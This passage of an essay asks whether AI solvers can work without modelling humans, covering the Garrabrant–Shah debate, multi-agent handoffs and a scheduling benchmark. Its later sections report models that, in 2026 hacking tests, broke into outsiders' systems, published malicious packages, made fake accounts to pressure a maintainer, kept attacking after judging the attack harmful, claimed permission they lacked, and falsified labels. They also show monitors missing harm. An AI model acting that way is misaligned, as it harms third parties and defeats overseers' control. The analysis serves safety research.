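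Kumar and Garrabrant list several lines of safety research that don't rely on human models, including ways to limit an AI's side effects and to interrupt it safely. Shah answers that these methods make a system safe without making it useful, and that useful systems built with them will still have to model humans. He allows one possible exception, AI tools with formal specifications, though he expects their usefulness to be limited too. A solver that receives only typed fields or a graph is close to that exception.

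He also doubts the strategy. He thinks developers could build AI without human models, but that it would help only if nobody built the more useful kind first. That would take strong global coordination, or one developer so far ahead that it could accept the disadvantage. This objection is weaker against a pipeline, where the planner still has a human model, but it still applies because a competitor whose solver reads everything may get better designs.

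### Which traces of people matter?

Another critic of Kumar and Garrabrant went further than Shah and argued that nearly every practical concept is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. A measure of side effects, for instance, has to treat some changes in the world as important and ignore others, and people's values guide that choice.

The reply in the same discussion was that independence from humans is only a means of avoiding particular hazards. If a definition of "human-independent" allows only fundamental physics, researchers should drop the definition and return to their reasons for wanting one. The critic still saw an unavoidable trade-off between safety and practicality, and suggested keeping physics as a benchmark to show where human ideas had entered a design.

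For a solver, the reply about hazards seems right, and it weakens Shah's argument somewhat. Any information about what people want is also information about people, but some of it is far more useful for deceiving them than the rest. Knowing the weight limit helps the solver choose a good container and gives it little it could use against anyone. Knowing that Helen Marsh checks only the cost and the stops helps it only to get its bus lines approved. A developer can ask whether each fact would still matter if nobody inspected the result. Some facts will be hard to classify. If the committee dislikes transfers at Market Square because the crossing there is dangerous, its objection is information about good design as well as about the committee.

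A third commenter gave the example of a police data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The model captures something about criminals and detectives, but nobody would fear that it was close to planning the perfect crime. The point is fair for simple models but less reassuring for a solver, because its developers want it to be very good at searching for plans.

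### The task or the training method?

Garrabrant and Shah returned to the question in a recorded 2021 conversation. Shah proposed rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. In his view, a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what people want it to do, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. For example, a system that answers physics questions would learn fairly little about people even if people trained it, while one that sells things would learn a lot under any training method.

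Garrabrant thought this left out what the people who train a system have to do. They may give feedback on the system's results or on the process that led to them. For the bus-line solver, feedback on results could be a total travel time, which a program can calculate. Feedback on process would come from engineers who read the solver's reasoning and marked the steps they thought sensible, and those marks would contain a lot of information about how engineers think.

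Shah accepted this, and said he had not appreciated it when the conversation began. He agreed that feedback on results can be largely independent of humans, but that feedback on process will carry a lot of information about them unless there is some correct way to judge reasoning that has nothing to do with humans. He guessed that feedback on process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up, and add about 1 per cent in a sales system. The technical systems that start with the least information about people would therefore benefit most from feedback on results alone. But Shah was reluctant to give up feedback on process, because it may catch bad reasoning that happens to produce a good result.

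Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had also changed since 2019. He now cared most about whether inspectors could tell what a system was thinking about. With enough research, he thought, they might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a very capable system that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that models them to manipulate them. On this view, context makes inspection harder even when the solver does nothing bad with it. If the planner mentions the committee, the solver has an innocent reason to think about it, so an inspector learns very little from finding such thoughts.

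They ended with several disagreements:

- Shah was much more optimistic about oversight. He thought a system could learn a fair amount about people while its overseers still kept it from manipulating them.
- He would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from humans, because the alternative is something like evolution. The general models that now prove new theorems did learn from human text, which fits his bet.
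- He found a science-only system less risky than the alternative if it was somewhat smarter than people, but much scarier if it was vastly smarter. A system that wanted resources would have a reason to study humans and might do so very quickly.
- Overall, he put the approach that relies on human oversight at more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant had no plan that he thought likely to work, and wanted research on both approaches because their risks differ in kind.

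They agreed on some points not in this list. Shah, too, favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, and both thought a system could do at least some scientific work without modelling people.

### A protein, a theorem and a computer chip

Shah's example of such work was AlphaFold. It receives a protein's sequence as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The request includes no purpose because a protein folds the same way for a drug company as for a student. Researchers can check the prediction against a measured structure.

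Formal provers are programs that search for proofs a computer can check, and they need almost as little. This is a complete request in Lean, a language for such proofs:

```
theorem thm_1 (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The request is for a proof that for every natural number n there is a larger prime number p. Lean's checker will accept or reject the result. The request does reveal that somebody finds prime numbers worth naming, a small clue about how people think.

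The drawback of such a short request is that the solver takes it literally. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose the planner asks for a proof that n − m + m = n for all natural numbers n and m. This is false in Lean, since 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. A solver familiar with human mathematicians might guess that the planner meant ordinary subtraction and suggest a correction. A restricted solver can return only the counterexample, so the planner has to find the mistake itself.

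OpenAI's mathematics run of October 2026 shows that short requests can also be enough for important research. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) puts the number of problems with solutions or progress at 372. But these requests relied on what the model already knew. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" is four words long because the reader already knows what the hypothesis is, and a general language model also knows who posed a problem, why it is famous and what mathematicians would count as a solution.

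A planner has to write more for a solver with less built-in knowledge. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues removed personal details from prompts, they found that the small model needed far more of those details than GPT-5 did. Filtering a solver's training text could therefore lengthen the planner's messages, and longer messages have more room for leakage.

Chip design is a harder case. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, an online post, argues that developers can keep unwanted information from an AI with "no performance penalty" if they seal its computer and give it only inputs that would be equally likely in another universe. Its author thought technology would be a reasonably safe subject for such an AI. A critic replied that an AI asked for a way to make faster processors would need to know in detail how today's chip factories work, which tools are available and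 how compilers translate code. It would also need a description of what counts as a working processor and, ideally, a discussion in English about which trade-offs to make. To carry the project through, it would have to buy land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The critic thought that at best a few extremely narrow slices of this work could meet the post's condition. The author conceded that this might be a big problem, but still wanted experiments to find out how much a sealed AI could do.

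Much of what the critic lists is technical knowledge, such as how a factory etches silicon, which a solver is allowed to have even though people built the factory. But some design choices depend on what customers will tolerate, such as how much extra power a chip can use to run faster. The planner could send a power limit, as it sent a weight limit for the container, but a new processor involves thousands of such choices, and engineers discover many of them only halfway through. A solver could still arrange the parts of a chip to shorten the wires between them, because the request is just a list of block sizes and connections, much like the graph of bus stops.

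### What builders of agent systems learned about short instructions

Companies that build agent systems have had to find out how much one agent must tell another, though they were trying to improve performance and gave little thought to limiting what agents know. In the research system Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search separately and report back. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's advice that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

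Anthropic at first let the lead agent write short instructions. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* retells one case in which the instruction to research the semiconductor shortage was so vague that the subagents could interpret it differently or repeat one another's searches.

None of the four things a subagent needs is a fact about the person who asked. Teaching slides from UT Austin compare a bad request with a good one. The bad request is to research subagents, report what matters and be thorough. The good one is for the measured costs of agent teams, and it names the sources to use, allows at most five claims with a supporting passage for each, and sets a stopping point. The good request is longer, but it reveals no more about the person who sent it. If anything, the bad request depends more on a human model, because an agent can't report what matters without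 some idea of what matters to the reader.

Walden Yan, a co-founder of the software company Cognition, took a harsher view of dividing work between agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), jxnl.co's discussion with Yan, compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost as it passes along. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of Yan's argument, agents that receive only a message about their own subtask tend to misread it because they don't know which decisions other agents have already made. Yan's remedy is to share the full record of what every agent has done, which would defeat the purpose of keeping a solver ignorant.

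Yan's example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. As Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* describes it, one agent draws the background and another makes the bird. The first might produce a world in the style of Super Mario and the second a photorealistic bird, each competent but mismatched. The missing information concerns the game, and a planner could have sent it in a field called "art_style", but it would have had to know in advance that the agents might choose different styles. With a full record, the planner doesn't have to predict what will matter.

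Cognition (2026) later softened its position. It announced in April that circumstances had changed and that it now used a few specific multi-agent arrangements. In one, an agent reviews code that another has written. ZenML, a software company that summarised the announcement, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58 per cent of them severe. According to gu-log, a technology blog, the reviewer starts with a clean context, with no history of how the code was written, and only one agent makes changes. ZenML adds that Cognition still finds it hard to train models to communicate and delegate well.

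Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, gives similar advice. It warns that every handoff loses context and that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent. In one Anthropic experiment, agents assigned the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The guide recommends dividing work only where one part needs little knowledge of the other, as with two components that have an agreed interface, or a verifier that runs tests without knowing why the code was written. It advises against splitting the planning and building of a feature, because the two jobs share too much context. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what advanced models can do, also finds that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another, as they do in large software projects.

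A little context can even work better than a lot. In one of the guide's examples, a customer support agent diagnosing a technical fault would have to read more than 2,000 tokens of unrelated order history if it looked up the order itself. A separate agent can look up the order instead and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Roh and colleagues' shopping agents also did better in most conditions without the irrelevant details.

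The work is split between a planner and a solver by what each is allowed to know, which may not be where it divides easily. This split suits a thermal calculation well but a long design project badly. These reports also suggest that a restricted component could be easier to use as a checker than as a designer, since a checker needs only the finished work and a list of criteria. But the criteria have to be explicit. Anthropic warns that verifying agents often declare success after one or two tests pass.

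### Scheduling meetings without showing the calendar

The builders' reports contain few measurements of how much context a task needs. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures this for scheduling meetings. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 time slots, most of them already taken. They must schedule five meetings, one after another, each with three participants. Moving an existing errand causes disruption, and only its owner's agent knows how much. That agent also sees a private reason for the errand, such as an appointment at an eating disorder clinic. The researchers know the least disruptive schedule possible, so they can calculate how much unnecessary disruption the agents caused.

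The first trials used four fixed protocols, ordinary programs that exchange set messages instead of conversing. The table shows the results for the 45 tasks in which some errands were harder to move than others.

| Protocol | What participants share | Meetings scheduled | Unnecessary cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot | 100% | 0.32 | 12.40 |
| DSM-welfare | Scores for many slots | 99.1% | 0.46 | 23.55 |
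| SD-MAP | Yes or no, one slot at a time | 63.1% | 3.64 | 0.08 |
| DSM-private | Scores for few slots | 48.9% | 2.08 | 0.00 |

Leakage here measures how far the other agents' beliefs about each slot moved from 50/50. A slot counts as 0.5 if they became certain of its state.

The two protocols that shared almost nothing failed to schedule a third to a half of the meetings. But leakage alone doesn't explain the results, since DSM-welfare leaked nearly twice as much as IMAP and did slightly worse. The protocols also differ in how they search. In principle, a yes or no for all 16 slots is enough to find one that suits everybody, so SD-MAP probably fails partly because it proposes slots one at a time. Its cost is high because participants never say how much they would mind moving an errand, so it accepts the first slot that everyone can manage.

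IMAP scheduled every meeting from a list of numbers, without the reasons behind them. The other agents had to be told that an hour was hard for somebody to give up, but not that the person had a clinic appointment then. This result is encouraging for a solver's developers, and it doesn't depend on what the agents learned in training. But the numbers are still facts about people, since they show which hours each person would hate to lose.

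Zou and colleagues then gave the calendars to seven language models, which could message one another freely. None of them revealed a private reason. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3 per cent of the messages the researchers examined, compared with 29.2 per cent for the other models. In the tasks with varied costs, it had an unnecessary cost of 1.49, while the other six ranged from 0.24 to 0.59. The researchers suggest that the other agents therefore lacked the information they needed to share the burden fairly. GPT-5.4 Mini may have been following its instructions, since every agent was told not to share its cost function and to describe difficulty only in words.

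Sharing little information did not always lead to bad schedules. Llama 4 Maverick leaked the least in these tasks and also had the lowest unnecessary cost, although it scheduled only 77 per cent of its meetings. The number of messages did not indicate schedule quality either. Whether a message contained useful facts about availability and cost mattered more.

### When people are part of the specification

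For any task, a developer can ask whether a good answer would still be good if different people had requested it. Sorting tasks this way gives a rough idea of how much a solver has to know:

| Task | What the solver needs | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a formal statement | The statement | Which statement is worth proving |
| Predict a protein's shape | The sequence | What somebody will do with the shape |
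| Arrange the blocks on a chip | Sizes and connections | What the chip is for |
| Design a vaccine container | Limits on weight, temperature and time | Where the limits come from, and any the planner forgot |
| Lay out bus lines | Trips, driving times and number of buses | The trips themselves, and what makes a journey good |
| Design a new processor | Thousands of choices, many of which arise during the work | Most of the trade-offs |
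| Negotiate with a supplier | What the supplier wants and will accept | Nearly everything |

The first three tasks can be fully specified without information about people, so removing it from the request does little or no harm to the work. Shah's argument hardly applies to them, because information about what people want was already used to choose the problem. A mathematician who asks for a proof, for example, has already chosen what to prove.

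The container and bus line problems involve people, but a planner can express most of what matters as numbers. Because the solver has no information about those people, the planner has to specify every requirement in advance. When it omits one, the solver returns a design that meets the specification but is useless, and the planner has to send a correction. Developers could count these corrections. A container design that needs two is a good task for a restricted solver, but if the planner is still sending corrections after 20, the task probably depends on people more than it seemed to.

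A negotiation is about what the supplier wants, so a planner that removed the supplier's wishes would have nothing left to send. The same is true of writing a permit application or, as Hubinger pointed out, of helping to align another AI with human wishes. Those jobs have to stay with the planner or with people. Designing the new processor falls in between. A restricted solver could do parts of it, such as arranging the blocks, while the planner or human engineers settled the trade-offs, but someone would first have to find where the work divides cleanly.

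## Can hiding context make a component more dangerous?

Hiding context makes a solver less useful and may also remove a safeguard. A component that doesn't know whom its work affects can't recognise that the work is harmful, so it can't refuse or warn anyone. In the numbered graph of the bus network, node 11 is St Anne's Hospital and node 5 is the Retail Park. The solver minimises total travel time, so it counts a minute's delay for a nurse the same as a minute's delay for a shopper. If it could read the names, it might point out that running one bus an hour to the hospital is a bad idea, even if the network scores well.

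A solver can't recognise bad intentions either. The request for a vaccine container would look the same if it came from a smuggler. More generally, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can misuse a combination of models even when each one is safe on its own.

A solver would need to know what its work is for to refuse harmful work, such as helping a smuggler. But it is hard to give a solver that information without also giving it the means to interfere with legitimate work. When Lynch and colleagues told Claude Mythos Preview what its labels were for, it falsified most of them.

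### Four tests that reached real systems

Several incidents in 2026 show what capable models can do with false or missing context. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had disclosed three on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and found the fourth in August.

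An outside company had built the tests. Each gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. They also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

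Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public collection of Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and it took the companies' scanners for scripted actors. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems, but the model had clearly recognised only 1 per cent as real during the run.

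An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It then broke into an outsider's system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The company had almost the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had permission, it said yes in 75 per cent of cases. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, it always admitted that it had none.

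In the remaining case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it went on to break into somebody else's machine.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned. It blamed "biased reasoning", meaning they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

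### What changed when the models got true information

The false statement about the internet gave the models an excuse, but they also had plenty of evidence that it was false. Anthropic edited the records of the runs and let the models continue from there to find out whether better information would have stopped them. The table shows how often they still acted against the real target.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Still acted |
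|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message to the model forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the server was on the public internet | 0% |

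With the stronger signs, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model carried on just as often. The explicit line always stopped it from using its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it then looked for a simulated one.

The timing of warnings mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since. A solver's developers therefore can't assume that a warning in the system prompt will still work hours into a job.

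The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. This time the internet access was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

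*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed this run in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and applied up to 16 edits to it. Some edits removed misleading clues, and others stated that the model was on the live internet or that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

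With all 16 changes in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, though it seemed to understand the new information. After about four changes, it usually said, when the researchers asked it separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Knowing whom its work affected let it recognise the harm but did not make it stop. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

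It isn't clear why one plain sentence was enough in Anthropic's experiment when 16 changes were not enough in the UK one. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest tool result, before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. In the UK replay, the model was about to submit the code, and the corrections were scattered through a long summary. The difference in timing would fit Anthropic's suspicion that a model tends to continue a course of action because it has already started it.

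Five other models also often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing its alignment.

Järviniemi and colleagues also report a wider test with 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. When they held back, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other five mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

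Those five models provide the best evidence here for the objection, because a solver that didn't know outsiders existed could not have held back out of concern for them. But the evidence is fairly weak. Newer Claude models often recognised that they were in an alignment test, so they might behave worse elsewhere, and GPT-6 Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated.

### Leaving the judgement to the planner

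Supporters of a restricted solver can reply that nobody expected it to judge harm. The planner and the system's users have the information that node 11 is a hospital, so they can refuse a harmful job before it reaches the solver. The planner can also express some concerns as technical conditions. For example, it can protect patients by requiring at least four buses an hour at node 11, without revealing that the node is a hospital.

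This reply makes the planner's judgement the only safeguard, unless people check its decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner wrongly accepts 2 in every 100 harmful jobs. A solver that didn't understand the jobs would leave that number at 2, but one that did, and refused 60 per cent of those it received, would reduce it to 0.8.

But the second check is worth that much only if the solver and the planner make different mistakes, and the same excuse may work on two models with similar training. The UK replay is another reason to doubt the check's value, because Mythos 5 could say its work was harmful and still do it. Hiding context from a solver like that would remove very little protection, much less than hiding it from a model that reliably refused harmful work.

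The planner's judgement could be a bigger problem, because the planner would be a general model like those in the incidents. If it wrongly concluded that a city was fictional, or that somebody had approved a plan, it would still send the solver an ordinary table of numbers, and nothing in the table would show the mistake.

Another model could monitor the planner, but its performance depends on what it reads. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews records after the event. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. In this case, hiding context made the monitor better at recognising harm.

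The internal research model's run had the opposite result. The monitor caught the harm only because the model had noticed it and written about it. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the instructions, tool calls and results. A developer could run the monitor with and without the model's written comments and investigate if either version raised an alarm, though this would cause more false alarms.

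### General models with missing facts

The systems in these cases were general language models that knew what companies, owners and permission are but had false or missing information about one situation, so none was a solver without models of humans. All the cases come from hacking exercises. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues give no evidence on how far their results apply to other work.

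A solver that knew nothing about people or companies might be safer in one respect, because it could hardly excuse an attack as Opus 4.7 did, by assuming that a real company had some arrangement with the organisers. But it wouldn't need an excuse if it didn't know that computers have owners, because it would then have no reason to leave a machine alone when breaking into it would help with the task.

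The danger therefore depends largely on what the solver can do besides answer. If it can only return lists of bus stops, it can't break into anything, and it can cause harm only through the planner or the people who use its designs. If it needs tools that reach other systems, its developers can give it a list of permitted addresses and have ordinary software block the rest. The list would reveal little about people, and the solver wouldn't have to judge whom an action might hurt.

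The solver also needs a way to give up. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and told the model it wouldn't be penalized for using it. The model always quit within four turns of losing its target. A restricted solver could have a similar option, such as returning "no_solution" when it can't meet the planner's conditions. The solver would only need to understand the technical problem to use this option.

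Leaving information out is also different from falsifying it. The numbered graph omits the hospital's name but contains nothing false. A developer who told the solver that the graph was only a puzzle would be deliberately repeating the mistake in Anthropic's tests. Even without a false story, the solver might treat every job as a puzzle. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. A solver that received numbered graphs in training and at run time would have almost no way to tell an exercise from a real city, so its developers would have to train it to take the same care with both.
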